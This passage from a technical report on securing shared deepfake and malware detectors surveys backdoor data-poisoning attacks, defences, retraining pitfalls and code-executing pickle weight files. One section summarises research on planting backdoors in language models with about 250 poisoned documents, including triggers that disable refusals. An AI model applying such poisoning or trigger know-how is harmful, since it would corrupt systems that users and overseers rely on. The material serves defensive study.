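where *η* is the step size. A clean sample has *t(x)* = 0, so it never changes *v*, and *v* never affects its verdict. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger, therefore stays high, and a test on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor.

In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned samples carry false labels. For example, the attacker takes a fake face with *s* = 4, which the detector rates 98% likely to be fake, adds the trigger and labels it genuine. Each such sample changes *v* by about −0.98*η*. Once *v* falls below −4, the trigger outweighs the evidence that the face is fake, and the detector accepts it as genuine. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to a genuine face and leaves the correct label. If *s* = −4, the detector already gives the right answer with 98% confidence, so *v* changes by only about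 −0.018*η*. This is roughly 55 times smaller than the dirty-label change, and clean-label attackers need some way to overcome the difference.

Real networks have no separate weight for the trigger, so learning it can make other verdicts less accurate, though usually not by much. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests of simple classifiers on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs classified as the attacker wants, was 97% to 100%. On clothing pictures without the trigger, the largest drop in accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, in a test with 20% of the training data poisoned.

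An early deepfake experiment showed that a trigger can mislead a detector much more than wrong labels alone. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, trained a detector on about 933,000 real and fake faces. When they swapped the labels of a quarter of the faces, accuracy fell by only 0.04, and with 37.5% swapped it fell by 0.07. They then put a chessboard pattern covering 0.1% of the image in the corner of 5% of the faces, and labelled those faces real. The resulting detector classified every fake test face with the pattern as real.

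### An invisible trigger with a passcode

Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) point out in *Where the Devil Hides* that a person can spot a mislabeled stop sign in a traffic-sign dataset but not a mislabeled deepfake, because good fakes and real faces look alike. They designed a trigger that people can hardly see and that differs from image to image, since a reviewer could still notice a chessboard pattern in the corner of an image. The attacker they consider supplies a dataset without knowing how the buyer's detector is built or trained.

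A neural network, the generator, takes a face and a passcode of 100 bits and produces a faint pattern to add to the face. A second network, the decoder, tries to read the passcode back from the altered face. Training the generator means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=2\,\mathcal{L}_{dis}+1.5\,\mathcal{L}_{rec}+\mathcal{L}_{sup}$$

The first term penalizes differences between the original face and the altered one, which keeps the pattern faint. The second penalizes the decoder's mistakes, so that different passcodes produce patterns a network can tell apart.

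The third term applies only to the clean-label version and strengthens the weak push described above. It rewards patterns that make an existing deepfake detector misclassify the altered face. A genuine face with such a pattern scores as fake, so *s(x)* is near or above zero instead of at −4. The detector in training can then reach the correct label "real" only by relying on the trigger, so *v* moves much faster. On four detectors, adding this term raised the clean-label attack's success rate from about 84 to 87% to 96 to 98%.

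Yuan and colleagues also add patterns made with ten other passcodes to many more images and leave those images correctly labeled. This ties the backdoor to one passcode by training the detector to ignore patterns made with the wrong one. Someone who steals the generator but not the passcode can't use the backdoor, and a defender who tries random triggers is unlikely to find it.

They tested the attack with 10,000 real and 10,000 fake faces from FaceForensics++, a standard research collection of real videos and manipulated versions of them. The targets were four general image networks and four specialised deepfake detectors.

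| | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the secret passcode | 10% of real faces, relabelled fake | 10% of real faces, still labelled real |
| Images with other passcodes | half of the real faces | half of the fake faces |
| Success with the right passcode | 98.8–100% | 90.1–97.7% |
| Success with a wrong passcode | at most 2.2% | at most 8.5% |

Clean accuracy never fell more than 1.3 points below that of the same detector trained on clean data, and it rose slightly for several detectors.

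The dirty-label attack poisons real faces and labels them fake, so the trigger makes the detector flag genuine material. An attacker could use it to discredit an authentic video by circulating copies that contain the trigger. The clean-label attack lets deepfakes through, but its success rates are lower. A dirty-label attack designed to let deepfakes through would probably work too, since Cao and Gong's did, but the figure of nearly 100% applies only to getting real faces flagged as fake.

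Yuan and colleagues give the poison rate as 5%, but this counts only the images with the secret passcode. In the dirty-label experiment, half of the real faces carry other triggers. These make up another 25% of the dataset, so the attacker has altered about 30% of all images, or 27.5% if "half" means half of the real faces left after the 10% that carry the passcode. In the clean-label experiment, the altered share is 30%. With one detector, they also tried putting the other triggers on fewer faces. Even the smallest set, a fifth of the remaining real faces, brings the altered share to 14%.

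These extra images seem to be needed only for the passcode. In a comparison with older attacks, apparently run without them, the new trigger had an average success rate of 97.3% on four detectors when 5% of the images were poisoned. An old method that faintly blends a fixed picture into each face reached 96.0%, so the new trigger's main advantage is that it is harder to see. Someone who publishes a whole dataset could alter 30% of it. A contributor who sends samples to a shared detector usually can't alter that much, so they would have to do without the passcode.

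Yuan and colleagues also tested detectors trained on FaceForensics++ on two other collections. Success rates were mostly high, but the detectors' clean accuracy was only 47 to 65%, close to guessing. If a detector already calls many genuine faces fake, a high success rate is weak evidence that the trigger causes that error.

Noise, compression and cropping had little effect on the trigger. Blurring weakened it quickly and, at the strongest setting, almost disabled it. An operator could blur every upload before classifying it, but heavy blur also degrades the faces and probably removes some of the traces a deepfake detector needs.

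Four common methods for repairing a trained detector did little to stop the attacks. The first fine-tunes the detector on clean samples equal to 5% of the data. In the simplified detector above, clean samples never change *v*, which suggests why this may fail. The second removes 99% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer before fine-tuning, and the third trains the backdoored detector to imitate its own fine-tuned copy. The fourth isolates the most suspicious 10% of the training samples and trains the detector to unlearn them. This last method worked best against the clean-label attack, but only lowered its success rate from 96.6% to 84.2%. The dirty-label attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time with all four methods.

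### Detectors that make their own fakes

Some deepfake detectors are harder to poison because they make their own fakes during training, by blending real faces, instead of using existing ones. If an attacker puts a trigger on a real face, the blending copies it into a fake one, so the same pattern appears with both the real and fake labels. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoned Forgery Face*, looked for a trigger that avoids this conflict.

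Blending involves shifting one face slightly against another, so they wanted a pattern *δ* that looks as different as possible from a shifted copy of itself. Adding up the differences for all shifts of up to *r* pixels gives

$$\sum_{m,n=-r}^{r}\big(\delta-T_{m,n}\delta\big)=K\otimes\delta$$

where $T_{m,n}$ shifts the pattern by *m* and *n* pixels. The right-hand side is a convolution, which slides a small grid of numbers *K* over the pattern. For *r* = 2, the grid is five by five, with 24 in the centre and −1 everywhere else. Its output is large where a pixel differs strongly from its neighbours, so maximising it produces a fine, busy texture.

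They added this texture to 10% of the training videos without changing any labels. They measured the result with a score they call BD-AUC, the chance that the detector rates an ordinary fake as more fake than one with the trigger. A score of 50% means the trigger has no effect. The score reached 99.7% on Xception, a detector trained on supplied fakes, but only 84.5% and 79.8% on SBI and Face X-ray, which blend their own fakes. A simple patch scored 48% on both, so it didn't work. These figures compare rankings and don't show how many fakes would pass at a given threshold. After the same four repair methods, the score on SBI was still between 81% and 86%.

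Liang and colleagues also asked 74 people whether fake faces with various triggers looked manipulated. Participants said yes for 37% of the images with the new trigger and for 50 to 88% of those with older ones. The study reports no figure for the same fakes without a trigger, so it isn't clear how much of the 37% was due to the trigger.

### A weaker attack on face-spoofing detection

Face-recognition systems use a related kind of detector to catch people who hold up a photo or a screen instead of showing their own face. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) describes an attack that embeds features of one chosen spoof image in pictures of live faces, with almost no visible change. A detector trained on these pictures should then accept that spoof as live.

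The attack reached a 100% success rate in two cases, but at injection rates of 50% and 60%. In another test, the injection rate was 80% and the success rate was 43%. The paper says that ordinary accuracy hardly changed, yet in one of the two successful cases the average error rate rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. An attacker who can replace half of the data has easier options, so this study adds little evidence that ordinary contributors could plant a backdoor.

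### Malware and object detectors

An attacker who submits malware samples often can't choose the labels, because antivirus scanners assign them. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) therefore added a trigger to harmless programs, which the scanners correctly label harmless. They used a public dataset of 600,000 Windows programs, each described by 2,351 features such as file size. The trigger was a combination of eight features, each set to a particular value. They chose the features and values using SHAP, a technique that estimates how strongly each feature moves a verdict toward malicious or harmless.

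A detector based on boosted decision trees recognised less than 3% of malware that had the trigger when 6,000 programs, 1% of the training set, were poisoned. It recognised less than half when 0.25% of the training set was poisoned. Accuracy on programs without the trigger changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless programs. Severi and colleagues' tool could set only 17 features in a working Windows program. With this restriction and the same 6,000 programs, two kinds of trigger got 41% and 44% of malware past the detector. A third kind, chosen to look like ordinary software, got 17% past. Adding a trigger also broke some of the malware, and only 61 to 66% kept its malicious function. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) continued this work with a selective backdoor against malware classifiers.

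Object detectors give the attacker more options, because their labels include a box around each object. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes how to edit these labels. The attacker can draw a box around the trigger so that the detector reports an object that isn't there, change the class of the boxes, or delete the box around an object with the trigger so that the detector misses such objects. In the building firm's dataset, a few bareheaded workers with a certain sticker and no box would look like an ordinary labelling oversight. Chan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on other, clean data didn't remove the backdoor, so a cloned public model may keep its backdoor even after a user retrains it on clean images.

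Later tests made these attacks look less reliable. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) repeated several of them on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos. The original class-changing attack succeeded 99% of the time by the usual measure, which counts an attack as successful whenever the detector reports the false class. But in 45 to 76% of cases the detector also reported the true class for the same object. Attacks meant to make objects disappear succeeded 29 to 62% of the time on two detectors and 32 to 98% on a third. Poisoning a much larger share of the training data didn't remove the failures. The paper's own method succeeded 97 to 99% of the time, but it changes the training procedure, so the attacker must train the model and hand over the weights.

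*Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes one of the weaker methods, which places triggers in the background of training images and leaves every bounding box correct. The detector learns to associate the trigger with background, so it misses objects that have the trigger on them. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, this worked 32 to 38% of the time with the original fixed-size trigger and 55 to 80% with triggers of random size.

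Backdoors in object detectors are also easier to notice. *DETOUR* (2026) reports that earlier attacks lowered the usual quality score on clean images by about 4 to 5% on average, a larger drop than the deepfake and malware attacks caused. Its own attack succeeded 94% of the time.

### Does the rate or the number of poisoned samples matter?

In the dictaphone example, with *k* poisoned samples and *n* honest ones, the detector's score settled at *k*/(*n* + *k*). If no honest sample contains the trigger, *n* is zero and the score tends towards 1, however much other data there is. Swapped labels have less effect because correct labels on similar faces counteract them. This explains why Cao and Gong's detector withstood 37.5% swapped labels but not 5% with a trigger. It also suggests that the number of triggered samples matters more than their share.

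In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoned training documents could plant a backdoor in language models. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

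They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to what a detector service does. They fine-tuned an existing model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned samples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the attack's success rate.

The detector studies in this table can't show whether this holds for detectors, because none of them varied the clean data while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed.

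| Experiment | Training samples | Poisoned samples | Effect of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with a chessboard, Cao and Gong | about 933,000 | about 47,000 (5%) | all fakes pass |
| Faces with a passcode, dirty-label, Yuan and colleagues | up to 20,000 | up to 1,000 (5%), plus the extra triggers | at least 98.8% of genuine faces flagged |
| Malware, any feature, Severi and colleagues | 600,000 | 6,000 (1%) | over 97% of malware passes |
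| Malware, any feature, Severi and colleagues | 600,000 | 1,500 (0.25%) | over half of malware passes |

Whether the proportion of poisoned images matters, or only their number, could depend on how long the operator trains. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning went through the data once, so the model saw each poisoned sample once, however much clean data there was. Many detectors are instead trained for a fixed number of steps. Liang and colleagues, for example, used 36,000 steps with 32 images each, or about 1.15 million image views. When the number of steps is fixed, doubling the clean data roughly halves how often each poisoned image comes up, so the proportion matters again. An operator who makes a fixed number of passes through a growing dataset is closer to the language-model case.

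Souly and colleagues note that larger models can learn from fewer examples, so small detectors may need more poisoned examples. BitMind's image detector, with 1.11 billion weights, is within the size range they tested, but ResNet50, one of the networks that Yuan and colleagues attacked, has only about 25 million. Continued training on clean data also slowly weakened one of the language-model backdoors. The exact figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be applied to detectors, although dilution probably offers them little protection too.

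An attack may need less poisoned data when some classes are rare. *RPP* (2026) reports a success rate above 95% with 0.3% poisoned data when some classes had far fewer samples than others. Shared detectors often have rare classes, such as a new malware family or the output of a new video generator.

Limiting each source to 1% of submissions therefore gives an operator weak protection, since 1% of a million samples is 10,000. If the operator instead capped each account at ten samples, an attacker who needed 250 would have to use 25 accounts.

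Majority voting among detectors trained on separate parts of the data could help more than its guarantee suggests. If there were 100 detectors and each still needed 250 poisoned samples to acquire the backdoor, an attacker would need 12,750 to backdoor 51 of them and overturn a unanimous vote. This is only an estimate, because a detector trained on a hundredth of the data might need fewer. Cao and Gong also name majority voting as one of the strongest defences against backdoors.

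### Inspecting the training data for triggers

A poisoned sample that looks normal to a person can still stand out in its representation, the list of numbers a neural network turns each input into before calculating its final score. Two well-known defences from 2018 train a detector on the suspect data, examine the representations, delete suspicious samples and train again.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced one of them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) sets out the procedure. For each label, the defender averages the representations *R* of all samples with that label and subtracts this average $\bar R$ from each. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction *u* in which the samples vary most. Each sample gets the score

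$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot u\big)^2$$

and the defender removes those with the highest scores, often the top 15%. If the detector has learned to react strongly to a trigger, the poisoned samples lie far out along *u*. In the original experiments, this often removed every poisoned sample and brought errors on triggered inputs to within 1% of those of a clean network.

The other defence, from *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), relies on poisoned and clean samples getting the same label for different reasons. A clean sample labelled "real" has the features of a real face, whereas a poisoned one has the features of a fake plus the trigger. The defender takes the representations of all samples with one label, reduces them to a few dimensions and divides them into two clusters, one of which may contain the poisoned samples. But *An Overview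 of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the method produces two clusters even when no samples are poisoned, so the defender still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. The overview also notes that the two groups don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

Both methods suit dirty-label attacks with obvious triggers. A clean-label sample has the normal features of its class, so it stands out less. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of spectral signatures on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defence was set to flag 135 images and, unrealistically, was given the class to search. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images.

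Severi and colleagues' malware results are similar. Spectral signatures removed at most 962 of the 6,000 poisoned programs, along with 45,000 harmless ones. That is 15% of the harmless programs, and removing 15% of the poisoned programs at random would have caught about 900. The method caught 328 in one detector's training data when the trigger was designed to look like ordinary software, which is worse than chance. A clustering method inspired by activation clustering caught up to 3,825, but it also discarded 102,251 harmless programs, about a third of them.

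A third method, the isolation forest, did much better against some triggers. It looks for samples that a few random splits can separate from the rest. It caught all 6,000 programs with either of the two more aggressive triggers and removed only about 11,000 to 15,000 harmless ones. However, it worked only when Severi and colleagues restricted it to the 32 most important features. With all features, it caught about 1%. It caught about 200 programs with the trigger that looks like ordinary software. That trigger was also the least effective, so an attacker who uses it to avoid this filter must accept that most of their malware will still be detected.

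Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested their triggers for deepfake detectors against spectral signatures or activation clustering, so it is unknown whether the triggers would survive either method. The extra passcodes could make inspection harder, because many correctly labelled images also contain a pattern from the generator.

Newer methods try to give guarantees. *RPP* proves that it will detect a poisoned sample if the trigger is larger than a calculated size. In its tests, smaller triggers made it hard for attacks to keep a high success rate at the same poison rate. *SAGE* (2026) cleans a dataset by comparing its samples with verified examples.

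Verified examples of hard hats are easy to get because a person can check the picture by eye. For deepfakes, an operator has to know where each recording came from. They can film genuine footage themselves and make their own fakes with current generators. Such a collection costs more than user uploads and covers fewer cameras, faces and generators, so it is more practical for checking submissions than for replacing them.

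## How honest retraining can make a detector worse

Retraining can damage a detector even if nobody attacks it and every label is correct. After a user adds fakes from a new image generator to the training data, the detector may miss older fakes or raise far more false alarms, even while the score on the training page goes up. A detector that never changes also fails, so users still have good reasons to retrain.

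### What retraining on local data gains

Detectors often can't recognise fakes unlike those in their training data. For *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) made over 60,000 fake face images with nine commercial websites, several of which don't disclose their methods. Two well-known detectors, Xception and F3Net, had AUCs above 99% on the research dataset their training data came from. On the new fakes, their AUCs ranged from 36% to 71% (50% is chance), depending on the type of forgery.

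Training a detector on the same type of fake it was tested on sometimes fixed its poor performance. UFD, a detector that uses features from a general-purpose image network, had an AUC of 11% on wholly synthetic faces before local training and 99.9% afterwards, even on compressed images. But for faces with one to three edited attributes, such as added glasses, its AUC after local training was only 45% on compressed images. Most detectors trained on one type of forgery also did badly on the others.

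An older service shows a similar pattern. In *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service*, Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2022) compared their service with a rival on three datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on real and on fake items. Their service led by 18 points on the dataset they had used in training, and by 2 and 5 points on the other two. They don't state whether they kept the test videos out of training, so the service may have memorized some of them.

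How badly a detector needs new data varies. Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors without further training performed close to chance on future deepfake methods. By contrast, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, put 36 image generators in order of release, trained detectors on those released up to a given point, and tested them on the next four. The average AUC was between 85% and 95%, depending on the network. The two studies used different fakes, so neither result shows how well a detector will do on the next generator. An operator should first test the current detector on the new fakes, since it may already catch most of them.

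### Forgetting older generators

In the retraining formula for a shared detector, the loss was a sum over stored samples and new ones. Fine-tuning on the new samples alone drops the stored samples from that sum. Training then changes any weight if doing so reduces errors on the new fakes, even if the detector starts missing old fakes, because those misses no longer add to the loss. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting.

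Das, Böse and colleagues (2026), in *Time to Fake It*, trained a face detector on 11 sets of fakes in the order they were published. When they used only the newest set each time, average accuracy on all the sets seen so far fell to 46.6% by the fifth, slightly worse than tossing a coin. When they kept all the old data, it stayed near 99%. With two methods that store a limited selection of old examples, it ended at about 88%.

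A high average accuracy can also hide a large gap between groups of people. Das and colleagues measured how much accuracy on the first set differed between skin tones, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The difference was 0.07 after the first round of training. After all 11 rounds, it was 0.06 when retraining included all the old data, but 0.55 with a method called SOYO. SOYO had the best average accuracy (93%) of the methods that don't keep all the old data, so an operator who looked only at average accuracy would probably have chosen it. SOYO learns a small add-on for each set of fakes and picks the one that seems to fit an image, and it picked the wrong one more often for darker skin.

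Forgetting also depends on what the detector learned last. In *DECODE*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a detector on eight generators in turn. With an ordinary fine-tuning method, average accuracy was 99.7% after the second generator but 69.5% after the fourth, a face-swapping tool. Accuracy on the first three generators had fallen by 40 points on average. After the eighth generator, average accuracy was back to 96.9%.

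Most of that drop turned out to be easy to repair. Cai and colleagues found that on images from one older generator, Google's Imagen 3, the detector still ranked fakes well above real images, but the boundary between the two verdicts had moved. They stored 50 real and 50 fake images for each generator, and after each round of training they used all the stored images to recalculate the network's last layer, which turns an image's representation into a verdict:

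$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of *X* holds the representation of one stored image, *Y* holds the labels, and *λ* keeps the new weights *W*, except the constant term, from growing too large. *W* can be calculated without training the network further. After the fourth generator, with 400 stored images, average accuracy was 96.4% instead of 69.5%. Such a small store needs careful checking, because one wrong label, whether a mistake or malicious, affects 2% of the real or fake images stored for that generator.

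The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into each new round of training. Pellegrini and colleagues tested a version that keeps all the images from the latest group of generators, then cuts that group's share to a half, a third, a quarter and so on as newer groups arrive. This table gives the average AUC on past generators for a smaller and a larger network.

| Data used for each update | ResNet-50 CLIP | DINOv2 |
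|---|---|---|
| New generators only | 82.1% | 96.2% |
| New generators and a shrinking share of old images | 89.6% | 98.7% |
| All images so far | 92.0% | 99.3% |

On average, replay used 43% as much computation as retraining on everything, and by the eighth update it used 26%. The larger network forgot much less, so a user who picks a small model to save money needs old data more.

Many users don't have the old data, for example because they cloned a public detector whose training images are private or gone. *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection* (2026) describes the same problem for fake voices and proposes training only a small added component, which adapts the new material to the unchanged old classifier. A cruder solution is to run both the old and new detectors and flag anything that either one flags. This keeps the old detector's abilities, but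 if each has a false positive rate of 1% and they rarely make the same mistake, the combined rate is nearly 2%.

Forgetting does no harm if the detector will never receive the old fakes again. A company that checks only images from one new app may reasonably give up accuracy on everything else. Pellegrini and colleagues consider it natural to give older generators less weight as they become obsolete. Forgetting is riskier in a shared detector, because many old generators are still available, and someone who wants to get a fake through can choose one whose images the detector no longer identifies reliably.

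### Learning the file format instead of the forgery

Suppose a user collects genuine photos from phones that save JPEGs and downloads fakes from a generator that saves PNGs. JPEG compression discards some detail and leaves faint traces in the pixels, while PNG compression does not. A detector can then separate the two classes using these traces, without learning anything about forgery. It will also do well on the user's test images, because they have the same difference in file format.

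Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, measured this on GenImage, a large public collection with JPEG photos and PNG fakes. They first compressed the fakes, and the detectors began to accept them as real. But compression might have destroyed traces of the generator, so this alone didn't prove that the detectors had learned the format. They therefore took genuine, uncompressed photos, which contain no such traces, and compressed those. A detector trained on fakes from the image generator Midjourney gave these results:

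| Format of the genuine photos | Correctly classified as real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 99.95% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

The detector wrongly flagged almost a fifth of the uncompressed photos and none of the heavily compressed ones, so someone could exploit the shortcut by saving a fake as a JPEG. Another detector, trained on fakes from BigGAN, classified every fake saved at quality 95 as real.

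Image size can cause the same problem. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of one fixed size, while most of the photos are around 450 pixels on each side. The detectors resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which can leave traces that reveal the original size. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more errors on genuine photos that were about the same size as the fakes used in training. A platform that shrinks only very large uploads could create such a difference if the phone photos exceed its limit and the fakes don't.

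To remove both shortcuts, they used only photos with JPEG quality 96 and sides of roughly 450 to 550 pixels, and compressed similarly sized fakes to the same quality. They also balanced the subjects. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. Accuracy fell in some tests where the fakes were the same size as those in training, probably because size had been helping the networks identify them. They also compressed PNG files before testing them, and an operator who trains only on JPEGs should do the same with incoming files.

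A detector can still learn compression differences when both classes are JPEGs, if different software made them. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which the real images all shared one set of compression settings and the fakes all shared another, so a program could tell the classes apart from the file header alone. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on this collection, but it is unknown how much of that came from compression. Grommelt and colleagues point out that random recompression during training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it compresses the real images a second time and the fakes only once.

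Format differences can mislead robustness tests too. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that heavy compression seemed to improve one method's results on GenImage. The real photos were already JPEG-compressed, so compressing all the images changed the photos less than it changed the fakes.

Before training the detector, an operator can look for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier on only the file type, dimensions, compression settings and file size. If the classifier can predict the labels from these, the detector probably can too. This check won't find every shortcut. For example, some generators add an invisible mark to their output, and a detector that learns the mark will miss fakes without it.

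### Why the score on the training page can mislead

If a platform's test images come from the same small collection as the training images, both sets share the same cameras, people, generators and file formats. The score then estimates how well the detector would do on more images from that collection, and those may be very different from the images other users send.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied AI-generated sexual images of real people on the message board 4chan. Their general AI-image detector could miss photos in which software had altered only the clothed areas, so they trained another detector to find these. They used 103 original photos and the altered version of each, with 164 images for training and 42 for validation. The new detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 1.0, meaning it made no errors.

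Forty-two images can't show that a detector is nearly perfect. If the true error rate is *p* and the images are independent, the chance of no errors is $(1-p)^{42}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/42}\approx0.069$$

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any error rate up to about 7%. The detector could wrongly flag 70 of every 1,000 unaltered photos and still have a reasonable chance of passing this test.

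The images weren't independent either, because they came in pairs. Cui and colleagues say they split the images 8:2, but not whether they kept the pairs together. Splitting 206 single images or splitting 103 pairs into 82 and 21 could both give the reported 164 and 42 images. If they kept the pairs together, the test used only 21 different photos. In the worst case, that amounts to 21 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate rises to 13%.

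If they split the images individually, each validation image had an 80% chance of having its partner in the training set. About 34 of the 42 validation images would then have shown a scene from the training set. This may not have helped the detector, since the partner has the opposite label and a detector that had memorized the scene would give the wrong answer. Near-duplicates with the same label, such as two frames from one fake video, are more clearly a problem because the detector can classify them correctly by memorization alone.

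Cui and colleagues also used early stopping, which normally means ending training when the validation score stops improving. They mention no separate test set, so the same 42 images were probably used both to choose the detector and to evaluate it, which tends to inflate the score. The detector added 2,363 images to the study's total of 24,105 images and videos. Even if many of these were false alarms, most of the total would be unaffected, but the number of partly altered photos is much less certain than an F1 of 1.0 suggests.

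To avoid these problems, a user should split the data into training and validation sets by source, before cropping or copying any images. All frames of a video, all versions of a photo and preferably all pictures of the same person belong in the same set. Users shouldn't leave the split to a platform that moves random images into the validation set. To find out how the detector handles new generators, the user should keep at least one generator's images out of training completely.

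Wrong test labels can push the score in either direction. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of images, but 10% of the test labels are wrong, and these errors have nothing to do with the detector's own. Its measured accuracy is

$$0.95\times0.90+0.05\times0.10=0.86$$

so a good detector looks mediocre. Labels from an older detector or from users' hunches can instead make the score too high, because the new detector may share their mistakes. For the test set at least, the user needs files of known origin.

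Comparing a retrained detector's score with published ones doesn't help much. Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) note in *DetectZoo* that papers choose thresholds, prepare files and split their data differently, so their figures aren't comparable. A user who wants to know whether a retrained detector is better should run it and the old one on the same files.

### An old threshold on new weights

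Retraining can change what a score means. Suppose a detector gives accurate probabilities for its training data, half of which is fake. Fakes from the new generator are easy to make, so the user adds many of them, and the new training set is 80% fake. If the detector learns the new proportion and the evidence in an image stays the same, the image's old score *p* becomes *p′*, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.8/0.2}{0.5/0.5}$$

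A genuine photo that used to score 0.30 now scores 0.63. With the threshold still at 0.5, the detector now flags it, although its ranking of images hasn't changed. AUC depends only on the ranking, so monitoring AUC wouldn't reveal the problem. Cai and colleagues' results on Imagen 3 show that the boundary can also move in practice while AUC stays high.

The best threshold also depends on the images. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) compared detectors on several collections of genuine images, and for most detectors the most accurate threshold varied between collections. A threshold chosen on the user's test images may therefore not suit the new weights or the files that other people send.

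Small changes in the false positive rate matter a great deal when fakes are rare. Take 10,000 images, of which 1%, or 100, are fake. The detector catches 90 of them both before and after retraining, but its false positive rate rises from 1% to 3%. If *π* is the share of fakes, *r* the share of fakes caught and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

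| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Genuine images flagged | 99 | 297 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 23% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| Share of flags that are correct if half the images are fake | 98.9% | 96.8% |

Before retraining, almost half the flags were correct. Afterwards, more than three quarters are false alarms, and reviewers have about twice as many flags to check. Yet overall accuracy falls by only two points. The last row shows what a user would see on a typical test set with equal numbers of real and fake images, where the same change looks harmless.

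The remedy is to set the threshold again for each new version. The operator collects recent genuine files from actual use, keeps them out of training, and scores them with the new weights. To get a false positive rate of about 1% with 1,000 files, they put the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest scores. They then check how many known fakes still pass it. (Comparing two versions reliably may take many more files.)

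When users set their own thresholds, as they can on Ultralytics' platform, the operator can't reset them all after retraining. The operator can instead convert the new scores to the old scale. If 1% of genuine files scored above 0.8 with the old weights and 1% score above 0.9 with the new ones, a new score of 0.9 becomes 0.8, and other scores are converted the same way. Each user's threshold then gives about the same false positive rate as before. But if retraining has made the detector worse at separating real from fake, it will catch fewer fakes at that threshold, so the operator still has to test it on fakes from old and new generators.

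## Weight files that run code when opened

Some weight files contain code as well as numbers, and a program that opens such a file runs the code. An uploaded weight file can therefore do harm before the detector gives a verdict, whereas wrong labels and outdated thresholds do harm through the detector's verdicts.

To rebuild a detector from its weights, a program needs a record of which weights belong to which layer, how the layers connect and what the classes are called. PyTorch usually saves this record with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. According to the software security company JFrog, pickle can reconstruct any Python object, and this flexibility also lets a file run any code its maker chooses.

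### How pickle rebuilds an object

A pickle is a list of instructions for building Python objects. The program that reads it, the loader, follows them in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where it adds and removes items only at the top. Most instructions put a number or some text on the stack, or group items together. But one kind gives the name of a function, which the loader finds in the machine's Python libraries and puts on the stack. Another, REDUCE, makes the loader take a function and its arguments off the stack, call the function and put the result back.

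PyTorch needs these instructions to rebuild arrays. In slightly simplified form, the loader restores one array of weights like this:

| Instruction in the file | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Find the function that builds arrays | function |
| Add a reference to the stored numbers | function, numbers |
| Add the array's shape | function, numbers, shape |
| Group the top two items as arguments | function, arguments |
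| Call the function (REDUCE) | finished array |
| Stop | the program receives the array |

An unrestricted loader calls any function named in the file. An attacker can name a function that passes a command to the operating system, and put the command where the numbers and shape would go. The attacker doesn't need to find a programming error in the loader, because loading a file normally involves calling functions. Promptfoo, which makes a scanner for model files, describes REDUCE as the primary mechanism of code-execution attacks through pickle.

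The attacker's function runs as soon as the loader reaches the call, before the loader has finished building the detector. If the rest of the file is damaged or contains a network that the service doesn't support, the user gets an error message, but the function has already run.

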